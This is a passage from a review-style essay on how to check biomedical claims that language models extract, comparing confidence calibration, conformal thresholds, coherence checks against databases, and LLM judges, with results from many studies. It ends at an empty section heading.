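| 0.65 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| All | 1,000 | 819 | 0.82 | | ECE = 0.076 |

The system is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the bottom one. The ECE doesn't show this, because it ignores the direction of each gap.

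A model can be underconfident on one type of text and overconfident on another. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 extract drugs, conditions, side effects and other entities from 1,000 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug labels. The model was mostly underconfident, with an overall ECE of 0.018. The exception was the section on use in children, where it was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.214, and only 74 percent of the entities were correct.

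On 100 chest X-ray reports, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick were overconfident throughout, with ECEs of 0.147 and 0.085. Results were worst for findings the radiologist had described as uncertain. Shrestha and Kim suggest that the standard wording of drug labels makes extraction easier than the scores imply, while radiologists write in shorthand full of hedges. A model may record a finding as definitely present when the radiologist wrote that it "cannot be excluded".

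Calibration also differs between models that are about equally accurate. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients, most of whom had had breast cancer or tests for it. With multiple-choice answers, Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.123, because it was underconfident. Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.0 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.039. But the gap between its score and its accuracy was 64 percentage points in its worst bin, which held too few answers to raise the average much.

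Stated confidence seems to be better calibrated now than in the models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, about half of GPT-4o's 0.127. Calibration still varied widely by subject, with an average ECE across the models of 0.041 for questions on skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

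The best result comes from a narrow extraction task. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes software that extracts findings from case reports to calculate clinical risk scores. When Haiku 4.5 judged whether a finding was present or absent, its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.014. Confidence scores can therefore be accurate on one task, but this doesn't show that they will be accurate on another.

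### Ranking

If a team reads only the claims that score below a cutoff, wrong claims need to score lower than correct ones. Good calibration doesn't ensure this. If 82 percent of a system's claims are correct and it gives every claim a score of 0.82, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help the team choose which claims to read. If a well-calibrated system halved all its scores, it would become badly calibrated but still rank the claims in the same order.

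Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If every claim in the table above had its bin's average score, the AUROC would be only 0.57, despite the modest ECE. A team that read only the 400 claims in the lower bins would find 91 of the 181 wrong claims and leave the 90 in the top bin in use.

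Token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, at least on ordinary exam questions. Bentegeac and colleagues tested both measures on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.87 with token probabilities and 0.70 with stated confidence. For Llama 3.1-70b, it was 0.84 and 0.58. With the best possible cutoff on token probability, 98 percent of GPT-4o's answers above the cutoff were right, compared with 66 percent of those below it, but 13 percent of its wrong answers were still above the cutoff.

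The ranking can fail on harder questions. In the study by She and colleagues, the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.78 on licensing exam questions but 0.51 on MedXpertQA, a set of ten-option specialist questions. The researchers also compared five kinds of score on 200 of the specialist questions, including stated confidence and agreement over repeated runs. None had an AUROC above 0.52. Four were below 0.4, so on those four, wrong answers tended to have higher scores than right ones.

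More capable models didn't reliably fix the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41 percent of the specialist questions correctly, far more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.41. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC, 0.61. These models had to answer largely from memory. Extracting a claim from an abstract is usually easier, so confidence scores probably rank those claims better. Still, the results are a reason to test the ranking on the hardest texts a system will read, because easy texts could make the scores look much more useful than they are.

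Dangerous errors can also have high scores. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini gave a rating of 8 or higher to 93.8 percent of its answers that contained clinically significant misinformation. The figure was 61.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100 percent for Grok. A hospital that had people review only answers rated below 8 would have missed all of Grok's dangerous errors.

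### When the information is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when the correct answer can't be determined. They took 500 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option in 38.2 percent of cases and GPT-5 in only 19.2 percent. In the remaining cases, the models picked one of the wrong answers.

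GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69 percent, from 81 percent on the original questions, where it was well calibrated (ECE of 0.040). GPT-4o's average fell only from 91 to 86 percent. As a result, GPT-5 gave wrong answers with at least 80 percent confidence in 18.6 percent of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 42.8 percent. In a separate test with the correct options restored, the researchers added warnings to the prompt that clinical details might be missing, but this barely changed the confidence of most models.

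A similar situation arises when none of an extraction system's permitted relations fits the text, as when MedKGent processes a report of a failed drug trial. The exam results suggest the model might choose the closest permitted relation instead of leaving the claim out. If it did so consistently, the wrong triple would get a high score. Nobody seems to have tested whether MedKGent does this.

### Recalibration

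Developers can correct scores if they have a sample of claims that people have marked as right or wrong. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that level, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. Temperature scaling uses a single number to make all the scores more or less extreme.

*Unknown is not normal* reports results for isotonic regression and temperature scaling, both fitted on 30 percent of the data and tested on the rest. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Haiku 4.5 from 0.014 to 0.002. For the token probabilities of Qwen3.5-9B, it cut the ECE from 0.048 to 0.002, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.033.

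These methods don't reorder the claims, so they can't fix a poor ranking. In the invented example, recalibration would lower the top score from 0.95 to 0.85. It would help the team to know that 15 percent of those claims are wrong, but they still wouldn't know which ones. She and colleagues tried five corrections on the specialist questions, including some that did change the order, and the best raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507.

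### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with a stated limit on errors. The version that Shrestha and Kim used limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. The developer chooses a target, α, and then:

1. People, or another trusted source, mark a sample of extractions as right or wrong.
2. Software finds the lowest score threshold at which no more than α of the accepted extractions in that sample are wrong.
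3. The system accepts new extractions that reach the threshold and sends the rest to a person.

In the invented table, the system would accept only the top bin at a target of 15 percent and send 400 of the 1,000 claims to review. No threshold would meet a target of 10 percent, because even the top bin has too many errors, so the system would reject everything.

Shrestha and Kim guarantee that the share of wrong extractions among those accepted is, on average, at most α. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new extractions come from the same mix of documents and difficulty as the marked sample. A threshold set on drug labels would have no guarantee on X-ray reports, and one set on last year's papers could fail after the model changes or a new class of drugs arrives.

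The drawback is the number of extractions that the system rejects. This table shows the results for the X-ray reports. Shrestha and Kim set the thresholds on half of the extracted entities and measured the errors on the other half.

| Target error rate | GPT-4.1: rejected | GPT-4.1: errors among accepted | Llama-4-Maverick: rejected | Llama-4-Maverick: errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
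| 5% | 100% | none accepted | 100% | none accepted |
| 10% | 59.3% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 41.7% | 15.1% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 15.1% |

At a target of 10 percent, GPT-4.1 rejected three times as many extractions as Llama-4-Maverick. The two models were about equally good at extraction overall, but Llama-4-Maverick made fewer false extractions and its scores separated correct extractions from incorrect ones more clearly. If MedKGent's 8.9 million triples had the same rejection rates, people would have to review about 1.7 million with Llama-4-Maverick's scores and 5.3 million with GPT-4.1's.

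The error rates also exceeded the 10 percent limit, with 12.4 and 13.0 percent of the accepted extractions wrong. A guarantee that holds only on average allows some misses, but the method also leaves no margin for chance. It uses the loosest threshold that meets the target on the marked sample, so the error rate on new data can easily be higher. Standard versions add a margin that depends on the sample size, which would have meant rejecting even more extractions.

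A collection can meet an overall error limit even when one part of it has many errors. On the drug labels, only 2.3 percent of all extractions were wrong, so a single threshold with a 5 percent target accepted everything, including the section on use in children, where a quarter were wrong. With a separate threshold for each section, the system accepted every entity from adverse reactions but rejected 59.8 percent from drug interactions, 41.5 percent from contraindications and 100 percent from use in children. The scores saved the least human work in these last three sections, which prescribers depend on heavily.

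These figures are all for single entities, such as a drug or a finding. On the X-ray reports, the same models had an F1 score of about 50 percent for extracting relations, compared with more than 80 percent for entities. Shrestha and Kim didn't set thresholds for relations, but with so many errors the system would probably have to reject a larger share of relations than of entities.

### Where the labels come from

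Recalibration and conformal thresholds both need a sample of answers that somebody has already judged, with enough examples of each kind of claim that gets its own threshold. For the X-ray reports, physicians had marked the correct entities, 2,763 in all, but only 88 of them were uncertain findings.

For the drug labels, another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the extractions as correct or incorrect. The threshold there limits how often GPT-5-mini would reject an accepted extraction. If both models make the same mistake, the extraction is counted as correct, so the threshold does not limit how often this happens.

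Human labels have weaknesses too. In the Finnish study, one oncologist answered the questions twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer in 87.4 percent of 1,927 cases. Saukkoriipi and colleagues excluded the rest, which made the reference answers more reliable but also removed the questions the oncologist found hardest. The models' scores may therefore be less accurate on a full set of records.

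The labels in these extraction studies record whether an answer matches the document, so scores calibrated on them estimate how likely a claim is to be faithful to its source. Calibrating scores for truth would require experts to judge each claim in the sample against the wider evidence, which takes much longer than comparing it with one source document.

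## Does fit with other knowledge show that a claim is right?

Coherence checks compare an extracted claim with something other than its source, such as the rest of a knowledge graph, other papers, a curated database or the output of other models. Many also use an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations allowed between them. These checks can catch mistakes that confidence scores miss, because a claim that a model misreads in every run may still contradict what is already known. They do much worse with plausible errors and with correct claims that are new.

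### Ontology rules, logic and graph models

The simplest check is whether a relation can join the kinds of thing in a claim. In SNOMED CT, "has finding site" links a disease to a part of the body, so (chronic kidney disease, has_finding_site, kidney structure) passes and (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area) fails. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model Qwen3-32B extracted the second triple from abstracts about diabetes, apparently because it took "site" to mean a place. This check can't catch (diabetes mellitus, cause_of, tuberculosis), because one disease can cause another. That triple is wrong because a bacterium causes tuberculosis, and diabetes only raises the risk.

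Software can also check for claims that can't all be true. A graph that contains (warfarin, increases, bleeding risk) passes this check until an extractor adds (warfarin, decreases, bleeding risk). The software can report the conflict but can't determine which claim is wrong, or whether each holds under different conditions.

Graph models estimate how plausible a claim is from the links already in the graph. One common model, TransE, gives every entity and relation a list of numbers and adjusts them until subject + relation ≈ object for the known triples. A new triple with a smaller gap between the two sides gets a higher plausibility score. In a graph with many statins that treat high cholesterol, (rosuvastatin, treats, high cholesterol) would score well even if nobody had entered it. In a graph built from papers published before 1999, (thalidomide, treats, multiple myeloma) would probably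 score badly because most papers on thalidomide linked it to birth defects, even though doctors now use it to treat this blood cancer.

### Other papers, databases and models

Another method is to search for papers that mention both halves of a claim. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, did this for about 13,000 pairs that ChatGPT generated from memory, each linking a disease to a drug, gene or symptom. They first looked up the names in ontologies and found 91 percent of the drugs but only 61 percent of the symptoms, largely because ChatGPT described symptoms in everyday phrases such as "itchy blisters". They then counted a pair as verified if at least one PubMed abstract contained both terms. Using abstracts from 2020 to 2024, they verified 90 percent of the disease–drug pairs, 89 percent of the disease–gene pairs and 62 percent of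 the disease–symptom pairs.

Diabetes and insulin passed easily, with more than 3,000 mentions together. A correct pair such as chickenpox and "itchy blisters" could fail because of its wording. A bigger problem is that wrong pairs can pass, because an abstract reporting that a drug failed against a disease also contains both names. Hamed and colleagues describe the link between lapatinib and non-small cell lung cancer as correct, but in a 2010 trial lapatinib alone shrank very few of these tumors. Their sample records pair breast cancer with carbamazepine, asthma with zidovudine, and high cholesterol with fluoxetine. All six names are valid, but these drugs treat epilepsy, HIV and depression, and none is a standard treatment for the disease it is paired with.

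In a follow-up, *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, Hamed and Rocha (2026) had seven models vote on which ontology term matched each everyday phrase for a symptom. All 10,000 phrases got a term, but in 23 percent of cases fewer than four models agreed. Voting improves the check on names but not the check on the link between disease and symptom. Hamed and Rocha warn that counting shared mentions doesn't show causation and may overestimate weak associations.

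Curated databases seem to offer a stricter test because people have checked the entries, but the result depends on how closely the claim has to match. In *ChronoMedKG*, Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues (2026) extracted the ages at which features of a disease appear. For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, the rare-disease database Orphadata gives a single range of onset, 1 to 5 years. The extracted range for delayed walking, 2 to 5 years, falls inside it. The range for heart muscle disease, 10 to 18 years, falls outside it but is still reasonable, because heart problems develop later.

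Across 2,563 diseases, only half of the extracted ranges fell inside Orphadata's. Ahmed and colleagues classified the mismatches by hand and judged 7.3 percent of all the ranges to be wrong. They accepted another 15.6 percent that differed from Orphadata by one stage of life, so a stricter reviewer might count more errors.

Developers can also require several models to agree. Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combined this with other checks on 40 cancer reports. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the claims, GPT-4o rated their plausibility, and Grok 3 altered each relation to look for contradictions. Each claim received a trust score:

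T = λ₁R + λ₂C + λ₃J

R is how strongly the evidence supports the claim, C is the share of differently worded prompts that produce it, and J is its plausibility rating. The weights add up to 1, and the system keeps claims whose score reaches a threshold such as 0.65. Because the score is a sum, plausibility can make up for weak evidence. With equal weights, a claim with R = 0.2, C = 1.0 and J = 0.9 scores 0.70 and passes.

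A schema check found 25 entities in the pancreatic cancer graph and 41 in the breast cancer graph that broke the rules about what a relation can connect. The system also accepted claims that at least two of the three models validated. A claim such as (HER2 status, determines, trastuzumab eligibility), which reflects standard practice in breast cancer, would probably pass. Grok 3 rejected a link between "hematuria etiology" (the cause of blood in the urine) and "diagnosis" as unsupported. About 73 percent of the extracted attributes, such as symptoms and tumor markers, were correct. Das and colleagues still consider expert validation essential for ambiguous or specialized claims.

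### A misleading claim that passes every check

The triple (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis) could pass all of these checks. Drugs can cause diseases, so the relation is allowed. A sensible consistency rule would accept it even alongside (clopidogrel, prevents, stent thrombosis), because some drugs can both prevent and cause the same condition, as drugs for an irregular heartbeat can. A graph model would probably rate it plausible, since clopidogrel has many links to stents and clots.

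Many abstracts mention clopidogrel and stent thrombosis together, and a curated database could well contain the pair. Several models reading the original sentence could all omit the genetic subgroup and the comparison with prasugrel. None of these checks tests for the missing information that a prescriber would need.

### GraphMERT's validity scores

Some errors of meaning are too subtle for fixed rules to catch, so Belova and colleagues used language models to look for them. Their ValidityScore is the share of triples that a judging model marks "yes" for validity. They used it to test GraphMERT, a small model that learns from diabetes abstracts and from triples in UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. The table shows the results for three sets of triples. The remaining answers were "maybe" or missing.

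| Source of the triples | Qwen3-32B as judge: yes | Qwen3-32B as judge: no | Gemini 2.0 as judge: yes | Gemini 2.0 as judge: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0% | 31.4% | 66.0% | 0.3% |
| GraphMERT | 68.7% | 10.8% | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| UMLS | 53.4% | 34.7% | 82.5% | 1.1% |

Both judges, Qwen3-32B and Gemini, rated GraphMERT's triples above Qwen3-32B's, so that result seems fairly secure. The scores themselves mean much less, because Qwen3-32B rejected more than a third of the triples from UMLS, a curated source, while Gemini rejected about 1 percent. The judges also disagreed about whether GraphMERT's or UMLS's triples were better.

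Some of the validity standards are open to dispute. Qwen3-32B generated seven relations between obesity and diabetes, including part_of, has_component and cause_of. Belova and colleagues accept only associated_with, which was not among them. Most of the seven are clearly wrong, but many doctors would defend cause_of, since obesity is a major cause of type 2 diabetes.

A graph can also score well because it contains trivial claims. One variant of GraphMERT had a slightly higher ValidityScore, 69.3 percent, which Belova and colleagues attribute to triples such as (diabetes, is_a, disease). GraphMERT's own errors included cut-off terms, as in (gestational diabetes mellitus, associated_with, twin), which should have ended in "twin pregnancy".

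### New findings and errors look alike

Checking claims against existing knowledge favors claims that repeat it. Belova and colleagues wrote a passage about slight changes in the gray matter of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, in people with chronic kidney disease. They asked models to complete the triple (chronic kidney disease, has_finding_site, …). Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "cerebellar gray matter". GraphMERT's pipeline answered "kidneys", which they count as correct because SNOMED CT lists no other site. That is reasonable, since a loose association with the brain belongs under associated_with, but "kidneys" leaves out the only new information in the passage.

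*GeneReL* shows how many claims this problem can affect. Its database contains 13,710 relationships between genes in the plant thale cress. The software could identify both genes in 6,569 of these relationships and compare the pairs with IntAct, a curated database of molecular interactions. IntAct lacked 5,651 of the pairs (86.0 percent). A score based on IntAct would treat all of the missing pairs alike, whether they were new findings, misreadings or relationships outside IntAct's scope. IntAct mostly records physical contact between molecules, while many of the extracted claims are about one gene regulating another.

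The GeneReL team checked 100 of the absent pairs against their source sentences and found 69 accurate, compared with about 90 in a sample of 100 from the whole database. Most of the extra errors were wrong gene identifiers. This makes sense, because swapping one gene for another often produces a pair nobody has studied.

Absence from IntAct is therefore a weak warning sign. If 69 percent of all absent pairs were accurate, deleting them would remove about 1,750 errors and 3,900 accurate claims. "Accurate" here means only that the claim was faithful to its source.

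*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in a tool that compares AI-generated answers with retrieved documents and a biomedical knowledge graph. If the graph neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the claim could be new science, an assertion without evidence, or something missing from the graph. Only further evidence can show which. In the early 1980s, the claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers conflicted with the accepted view that stress and acid cause them, but it turned out to be right.

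### When agreement is evidence

A familiar philosophical objection to treating coherence as proof is that false beliefs can fit together perfectly. Doctors once believed that excess blood causes fever, that bloodletting removes excess blood, and that bloodletting therefore treats fever. Written as triples, these claims would obey the rules, contain no contradiction, and have support in many old medical books.

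Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent. If two witnesses who have never met tell the same unlikely story, it is probably true, but a witness who only repeats what another said adds no evidence.

Databases often share sources. STRING, a larger database than IntAct, contains 70.9 percent of the gene pairs that GeneReL could compare. But STRING imports records from IntAct, so a match in both may come from a single record. These matches also require only the same two genes, so a claim that one gene activates another could match a record of the first gene repressing the second.

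Agreement between models can also rest on very little evidence. Ahmed and colleagues kept a triple only if at least two models had extracted it from the same document. This filter and the merging of duplicates cut 13.0 million raw triples to 460,497, of which only 1.6 percent had support from more than one paper. For the rest, agreement shows at most that the models interpreted a single paper the same way.

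Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For the three models, this is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

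Majority votes can therefore do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote often went against it. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

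Training a system to weigh the answers of several models can be more accurate than taking a majority vote. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a system trained to weigh answers by features such as their similarity and the models' confidence was right 60.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for the best single model and 52.2 percent for a simple majority vote.

None of these tests involved extracting biomedical claims. Agreement may be stronger evidence in extraction, where the models are given the text. But in the cancer reports, the accuracy of Gemini and Grok had a correlation of 0.88 across reports, so both were probably less accurate on the same ones.

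### What the checks are good for

Coherence checks are an easy way to remove malformed claims. Belova and colleagues kept only the triples that Qwen3-32B judged valid, then had the same model check them against their source texts. This filtering raised the share that the model found supported from 69.8 to 76.9 percent for GraphMERT's triples and from 40.2 to 55.6 percent for Qwen3-32B's own.

The second set shrank from 515,460 to 221,632 triples. By these figures, the filter removed about two thirds of the unsupported triples, but also about two fifths of the supported ones. A chatbot's developers might accept that loss, but a drug interaction checker gives no warning when an entry is missing, so it would be safer to send the rejected triples to a curator than to delete them.

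Coherence checks can also show experts which claims to examine. TripleCheck marks each claim in an answer as supported, unsupported or contradicted, shows the evidence and leaves the answer unchanged for the user to judge. It had an F1 score of 0.70 on SciFact, a test set of scientific claims. About 10 percent of the claims that SciFact lists as unsupported or contradicted had support in the knowledge graph. One of these, that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of the amino acid homocysteine, is well established. González and colleagues suggest finding better sources for such claims instead of calling them false.

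Software could flag a conflict for review without treating either claim as an error. If a graph contained both (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis) and (clopidogrel, prevents, stent thrombosis), a cardiologist who followed the flag to the two sources would very likely find the missing subgroup. This works only if the graph keeps both claims, and MedKGent's graph would keep only one.

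## Can another AI model do the expert's checking?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model. It costs far less than an expert and can check every claim in a large database. Current judges are useful for comparing a claim with a passage of text, but they are much less reliable at noticing missing information. The usual agreement figures can also overstate how well they perform.

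### How a judge works

The developer writes a prompt that contains the material to grade, a rubric that defines each grade, and the required format of the verdict. The verdict may be a yes or no, a score on a scale, or a choice between two outputs. Many developers also ask for a short reason.

A judge can check a claim only against the material in the prompt or what it learned in training. In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025), the prompt contains a text, the relations human annotators marked in it, and the relations a model extracted. The judge counts how many of the model's relations match the annotators'. This could reduce the labeling problem described earlier, because a judge can accept "results in" where the annotators chose "positive correlation". But this method works only on texts that people have already annotated.

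A newly extracted claim has no reference answer for an AI judge to compare it with. If the developer supplies the source text, the judge can check whether the claim is faithful to it. Given only the claim, the judge has to rely on its training, as Qwen3-32B and Gemini did when they rated GraphMERT's triples for validity.

To test an AI judge, researchers have experts grade the same outputs and then measure agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026, only two of which were about relation extraction. The review compared raw agreement with experts in 13 studies, where it ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83 percent. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that reported it.

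These figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. One judge had 80 percent raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, because most of the ratings fell into one category. Another agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. How often the experts agree with one another also matters, since a judge can hardly match experts who disagree among themselves.

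### Drug leaflets and speech recognition

Some of the most favorable results come from tasks in which the AI judge compares two texts. In *MEDAKA*, Sengupta, Selby and colleagues (2025) built a knowledge graph from about 13,000 drug leaflets on the website of Ireland's medicines regulator. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the side effects, warnings, ingredients and other details. The researchers checked 3,549 triples from 100 random leaflets by hand, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, graded the same triples with the leaflets in its prompt.

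| Verdict | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,427 | 3,439 |
| Partially correct | 88 | 86 |
| Incorrect | 34 | 24 |

The judge could draw fine distinctions. When a triple listed iron as an inactive ingredient of the painkiller OxyNorm, the judge marked it only partially correct because the leaflet listed iron oxide. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that a judge can be an efficient alternative for large-scale checks, with human evaluation as the reference standard.

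Speech recognition errors pose a similar problem, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning, as when software turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding". In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared what patients had said with what the software wrote in 298 cases and rated the clinical impact of each error as none, minimal or significant. They gave the same rating in 79 percent of cases and settled the others by discussion.

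On 50 test cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ratings the two clinicians had agreed on 90 percent of the time. One clinician's original ratings matched them 94 percent of the time and the other's 80 percent. Because there were so few cases, the confidence interval for Gemini runs from 82 to 96 percent. Ellis and colleagues had also tuned the prompt on 248 other cases rated by the same clinicians, so Gemini might agree less well with other clinicians.

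### Why similar totals don't show agreement

The MEDAKA totals are close, but they don't show whether people and the judge flagged the same triples. People flagged 122 triples as incorrect or partially correct, and the judge flagged 110. The judge could have caught 90 percent of the problems, if all 110 were among the 122, or none of them, if the two sets didn't overlap and all 110 were false alarms.

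Even in that worst case, the judge and the people would have agreed that 3,317 of the 3,549 triples were correct, a raw agreement of 93.5 percent, but kappa would have been about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. The judge probably did much better, as its verdict on the iron triple suggests, but the totals don't show whether it did.

The judge's sensitivity (the share of wrong claims it flags) and false alarm rate (the share of correct claims it flags) would be more informative. Both require comparing verdicts triple by triple. A precise estimate of sensitivity also requires many wrong claims. If the judge had caught 24 of the 34 incorrect triples, its sensitivity would be 71 percent, with a confidence interval from 54 to 83 percent.

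The judge also graded only the triples that Llama had extracted. When people read ten of the leaflets in full, they found that the graph was missing 79 of the 619 relations in the text. That is more than twice the number of incorrect triples they found in all 100 leaflets.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can get enough wrong examples by planting the errors themselves. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) did this with AI agents that work in a simulated patient record system. For example, an agent looks up a patient's potassium level and orders potassium if it is low. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

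Ghafouri scored each judge by its discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of the matching correct runs it flagged. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The results depended mainly on how much evidence the judges received. When they were given only the task and the agent's final answer, their discrimination was about 0, and they flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. When they were given the full run, including the data the record system returned, average discrimination was 0.75. The best judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, reached 0.81. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training, did worse than the general model and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges caught all nine.

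One type of planted error in these runs resembles an unfaithful claim, although the runs themselves are not extracted claims. In 60 of the copies, the agent reported a value that contradicted the record. This error was the hardest to detect, with an average discrimination of 0.45, and a majority vote of the judges caught only 35 percent of these copies.

Part of the problem may be that Ghafouri asked the judges to look for errors in a whole run and decide whether it was unsafe. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge's explanation included the fact that the value contradicted the record, but the judge had passed the run anyway. Asking only whether a value matches the source might avoid this. The prompt should probably also leave out the extractor's explanation, because adding the agent's reasoning lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18.

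### Why most warnings can be false

A judge that rarely raises false alarms can still produce mostly false warnings if errors are rare. Ghafouri calculated that when 1 percent of items are faulty, only 25 percent of the best judge's warnings would be real. When 5 percent are faulty, the figure is 63 percent. The formula is:

share of warnings that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of faulty items, s is the sensitivity and f is the false alarm rate. For Gemma 3 27B, s was 85 percent. The study rounds f to 3 percent, but about 2.6 percent (5 of the 193 correct runs) reproduces Ghafouri's results. The table applies these rates to 10,000 items and adds a row for an error rate of 12 percent, the lower estimate for MedKGent's triples before merging.

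| Faulty share | Faulty items | Faulty items flagged | Faulty items missed | Correct items flagged | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 15 | 257 | 25% |
| 5% | 500 | 425 | 75 | 247 | 63% |
| 12% | 1,200 | 1,020 | 180 | 229 | 82% |

In the first row, the 9,900 correct items so outnumber the faulty ones that flagging even a small percentage of the correct items produces three times as many warnings as the faulty items do. MEDAKA's error rate is close to this row's, since people judged just under 1 percent of its triples incorrect.

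How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged claims. If software deletes them all, it removes three correct claims for each wrong one. If an expert reads them, they will find an error in 25 percent, which is quite good compared with the 1 percent they would find by picking claims at random. At the same rates, a judge would flag about 16,000 of MEDAKA's 466,359 triples, and experts who read those would find about 4,000 of the roughly 4,700 errors.

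A judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate may differ from one task to another, however. In Ghafouri's test, gpt-oss-120b had a sensitivity of 96 percent but flagged 14 percent of the correct runs. If only 1 percent of runs contained errors, about 6 percent of its warnings would be correct. The same model flagged so few of MEDAKA's triples that its false alarm rate there can't have been much above 3 percent. A team therefore needs to measure both rates on its own claims before it can predict how much work a judge will save.

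### Missing information

AI judges have particular trouble with omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini could tell complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. Clinicians had recorded every omission in 540 answers, along with its potential for harm. For another 1,281 answers, clinicians had listed what a good answer should contain, and GPT-4.1 had checked the answers against the lists.

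DeLucia and colleagues measured how well each judge ranked the answers using AUROC, the same measure as for confidence scores, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on the first set and from 0.50 to 0.66 on the second, excluding one method on the second set in which the judges used the same lists as the reference. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90 to 92 percent of all answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

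Better prompts changed how many answers the judges flagged but had little effect on how well they ranked them. On the second set, adding examples and more detailed instructions to a five-point rubric raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama flagged from 27 to 68 percent, while its AUROC went from 0.65 to 0.64.

Even when an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons often differed. The reasons matched fully in 24.6 percent of these cases and had nothing in common in 30.2 percent. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, so these percentages also depend on an AI judge. In one example, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician called the answer incomplete because it didn't warn her about weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge's reason was that it didn't say when to stop exercising or which conditions make exercise unsafe. Software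 that rewrote the answer to fix the omissions the judge listed would have left out the clinician's warning.

A judge can recognize that an answer lacks a warning only if it knows which warnings matter. A condition missing from a triple should be easier to find, because the source sentence states it. But Ghafouri cites a study in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content and were close to chance on omissions. It is therefore risky to assume that a judge will notice a lost subgroup unless the prompt asks about it directly.

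### Approving known failures

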